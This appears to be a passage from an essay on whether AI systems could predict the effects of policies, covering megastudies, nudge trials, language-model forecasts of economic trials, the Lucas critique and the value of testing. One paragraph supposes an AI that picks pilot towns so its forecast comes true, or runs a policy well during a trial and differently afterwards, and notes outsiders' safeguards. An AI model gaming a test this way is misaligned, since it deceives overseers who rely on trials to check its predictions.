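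The models did better when Lee and colleagues asked about vaccination in a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. They forecast the number of new infections when the vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models compared beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, with about a quarter of its error on average. Textbooks explain how vaccines slow an epidemic, but not what a Freeciv civilisation does after losing three cities. Even so, without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations, a compact rule that needed only the facts in the report.

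### What field trials found

Researchers can test causal forecasts on real people by assigning an action at random. Random assignment prevents a hidden cause, such as a severe illness, from systematically affecting both who receives the action and what happens to them. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a *megastudy* as a study that tests many actions at once on one large sample and measures the same outcome for all of them.

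Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 gym members in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021). About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout. Impartial judges had failed to predict which programmes would work best. Researchers had also overestimated the effects, according to *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023).

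The judges failed partly because the test was too small to rank the programmes reliably. Collins points out in *Megastudy scepticism* that each programme had only about 1,000 participants, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 visits a week, while the largest effect was 0.4. Those figures imply that if all the programmes had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best of them look about 0.16 visits a week better than the average, and nobody can predict the part of the ranking that comes from luck. Duckworth and Milkman call this overestimate of the best programme the *winner's curse* and advise policymakers to adjust the winner's measured effect downwards.

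Vaccination trials had far larger groups. In autumn 2020, nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients received either one of 22 text messages about flu shots or no message, with about 30,000 people in each group. Every message raised vaccination, and the most effective one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports a later trial with millions of CVS pharmacy patients, which tested whether offering a free ride to the pharmacy would help further. The rides added nothing to the effect of the reminders, although both experts and laypeople had expected them to help a good deal.

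People can partly predict the effects of interventions. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, collected 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in a field didn't improve accuracy, and the more confident forecasters were less accurate. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks, and their forecasts were also informative but too optimistic.

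Published research can add to this optimism. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter, in academic journals and in the work of two government "nudge units" in the United States. In the journals, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. An agency that sent a million letters based on the journal results would expect 87,000 extra responses and might get 14,000. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, since a small trial usually reaches a journal only if its result is large. A superintelligence that learned about nudges from journals would also overestimate their effects unless it corrected for the unpublished trials.

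### AI forecasts of trial results

The best evidence that AI can predict the effects of real policies comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the plans that researchers, mostly economists, had registered for their studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. The models had no internet access, and the papers came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers.

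To compare different outcomes, Vivalt expressed each effect as a fraction of the outcome's standard deviation. Most of the effects were small, which makes Astra's errors less impressive than they look, although half were below 0.053. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of each error comes from chance in the trial itself. After Vivalt subtracted this part, where she could do so from the papers, Astra's average squared error was 0.015, less than half the 0.032 for predicting the average effect.

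The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Their ranges were meant to contain 80% of the results, and for five of the six models they contained between 75% and 83%. Results with wider ranges were harder to predict. Vivalt suggests running trials mainly where the range is wide and the answer could change a decision.

These forecasts are still far from certain. Suppose a training programme is worth its cost only if it improves wages by at least 0.10 standard deviations, and Astra predicts 0.15. The squared error of 0.015 corresponds to a typical error of 0.12. If errors follow a bell curve, the programme has only about a two in three chance of being worth its cost.

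The sample may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which tended to be easier to forecast, and could match only a minority of the original 14,103 questions to a usable result. She searched for earlier leaks of the results but can't entirely rule them out. The record covers programmes that researchers can randomise, which seldom include a new tax system or a treaty.

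### Why a rule can fail once a government uses it

A rule fitted to records of past behaviour under one policy may fail under another, because people adapt to policy. The economist Robert Lucas described this problem, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. It differs from the problem of published forecasts because people react to the policy itself, even if the forecast stays secret.

Suppose the unemployment rate *u*, in per cent, follows the equation

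*u* = 5 − 0.5(*π* − *π*ᵉ),

where *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation that firms and workers expect. For decades inflation wobbles around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. The records then show a neat rule, that every extra point of inflation comes with half a point less unemployment. A government that relies on the rule and holds inflation at 6% should get unemployment down to 3%. It does so at first, while people still expect 2%. Once they expect 6% and build it into wages and prices, unemployment returns to 5%, and the government has higher inflation and nothing to show for it.

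A forecaster who used the rule would have had an excellent record until the policy changed. Lucas was thinking of real forecasts like this. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States, though oil prices also contributed.

His remedy was to model what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's goals and the way they form expectations. A superintelligence might do this much better than economists have, but it would need evidence of how people behave under policies unlike the old one. Some might come from other countries' history. A local trial could add more for a policy such as a housing subsidy, but it would help little with a policy on inflation, because expectations about prices form across a whole country.

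### What a trial is worth

Whether to test a policy first depends on what is at stake and how sure the forecaster is. Suppose a policy gains 10 if it works and loses 60 if it fails, and a forecaster gives it an 80% chance of working. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the government shouldn't adopt the policy on the forecast alone, even though it will probably work.

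Now suppose a trial costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the government acts only if the result is good. The policy works and passes the trial with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It fails but passes anyway with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The value is

0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 − 1 = 5.

The trial is worth so much because it stops nine out of ten failures. But if the forecast is 99%, acting at once is worth 9.3 and following the trial is worth only 7.85.

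| Chance that the policy works | Act at once | Follow a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −32 | −1 |
| 80% | −4 | 5 |
| 90% | 3 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 9.3 | 7.85 |

With these stakes, running the trial is the best choice when the policy's chance of working is between about 47% and 96%. At 99% the trial is useless, because the policy would still have a 92% chance of working after a bad result, so acting would still be better than doing nothing. A government that understood this would ignore the result, and the trial would only lower its payoff by 1.

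### What could justify 99%

A superintelligence might well say it was 99% sure of a prediction. That would justify skipping the trial only if predictions it made with that confidence came true about 99% of the time. If they came true 90% of the time, acting at once would be worth 3 and the trial would be worth 6.5.

We can find out by looking at a record of tested predictions of the same kind. Three hundred correct forecasts about text messages from pharmacies would be little evidence that we can predict the effects of a reform of the banking system. The record also has to be long. If the true success rate were 99%, a run of 300 successes without a failure would still happen about 5% of the time, so we need about that many to be 95% confident that the success rate is above 99%. Acting at once becomes the better choice here when the success rate is above 96.4%, and being 95% confident of that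 takes 81 successes in a row. Both figures assume that the predictions are reasonably independent.

A good overall record for accuracy isn't enough, because a forecaster can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. In a simulated city, all 24 models that Lee and colleagues tested gave rare events too high a chance. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for events that happened in 1.5% of runs. Over long periods in Freeciv, the same models set their upper estimates too low. When they gave an outcome a 25% chance of exceeding a certain level, it did so 56% of the time. In forecasts of historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead, the figure was 82%.

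Simulated worlds are useful for testing predictions because they can supply thousands of rare failures that would take centuries to collect in reality. Expecting a good record in simulation to carry over to the real world is also a prediction, and it needs testing.

### Where testing fails

Some actions happen only once or can't be undone. A country can't test a treaty on a random half of the people it would affect, or fight a small war to find out how a large one would go. Duckworth and Milkman accept that many of the most effective policies may be impossible to test in field trials, since laws are much harder to randomise than messages and incentives. For such actions, evidence that a prediction is reliable must come from the record of other predictions, and people must judge how similar those are to the one in question.

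Some effects also take too long to appear. A trial of a nursery school programme can measure vocabulary at age five, but the programme's effect on earnings at 40 can't be measured for another 35 years. Early results are an uncertain guide to later ones. Only 8% of the gym programmes had a measurable effect after their four weeks ended.

A policy can work in a pilot and fail when it is extended. In Kenya, hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised pupils' test scores when a charity ran the scheme but not when the government did. The size of a scheme alone can also change its result. If a hundred job-seekers receive coaching in a city with few vacancies, they may get jobs that others would have had. The trial would look like a success, but coaching every job-seeker might create hardly any jobs.

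A test is also less reliable if the predictor can influence it. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. An AI that chooses the pilot towns, trains the staff and processes the results could make its own forecast come true without falsifying any records, for example by picking towns where the policy was bound to succeed. Outsiders can reduce this risk by sealing the forecast, drawing the towns by lot and measuring the results themselves. The risk is harder to reduce if the AI also runs the policy, because it could run it well during the trial and differently afterwards.

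Finally, the delay caused by a trial can reduce a policy's benefit. If the policy has a 90% chance of success, the trial is better than acting at once unless the delay destroys more than about 43% of that benefit. A slow pension reform will rarely lose that much in a year, but an epidemic response could lose more in two weeks. If the government can reverse a policy early, it may not need a separate trial. For example, if early reversal cuts the loss from failure from 60 to 15, acting at once with an 80% chance of success has an expected value of 5 instead of −4.

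### How much experiment does intelligence need?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. Experiments on cells and animals take time, however quickly the experimenter thinks. Some data don't exist yet, chaotic systems stay hard to predict, laws and habits slow people down, and the laws of physics can't be broken. Amodei expects a powerful AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments, but not to remove them all. On this view, testing remains a bottleneck even for a machine far better than people at deciding what to test.

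In Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), by contrast, a civilisation of extremely clever people receives a few images from outside its universe, one every ten years, and works out a great deal about the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky argues that people waste most of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

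The mathematics behind this is sound. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of equally likely theories, so ten well-chosen observations could single out one theory from 1,024. History offers some support too. Astronomers had known for over half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915, and to do so he needed a better idea more than new measurements.

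Confirming a theory takes more evidence than thinking of it. Three webcam frames of a falling apple can't show whether Einstein's or Newton's theory of gravity is right, because their predictions for the apple differ by far less than the width of a pixel. Even if ten observations are enough, they must be the right ones. If each is a three-year trial whose design depends on the previous result, the trials will take 30 years, however fast the machine thinks.

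Observations also generalise less well in society than in physics. An apple obeys the same laws as a planet, but a video of one town reveals little about how another would respond to a new tax. Some questions about causes also can't be answered from passive records, however large. Suppose the records show only how many police and how much crime each town has. More crime may lead towns to hire more police, or something else may raise both. Either explanation can fit the figures perfectly, so even a superintelligence would need further information to choose between them.

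That information can come from past events as well as from new experiments. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in a public health insurance programme and used a lottery to decide who could apply, which gave researchers an unplanned randomised trial. A superintelligence could search the world's records for thousands of these unplanned trials, many of which no economist has noticed. It might then need new trials only for policies unlike any in the records, though its predictions about those policies would also be the least tested.
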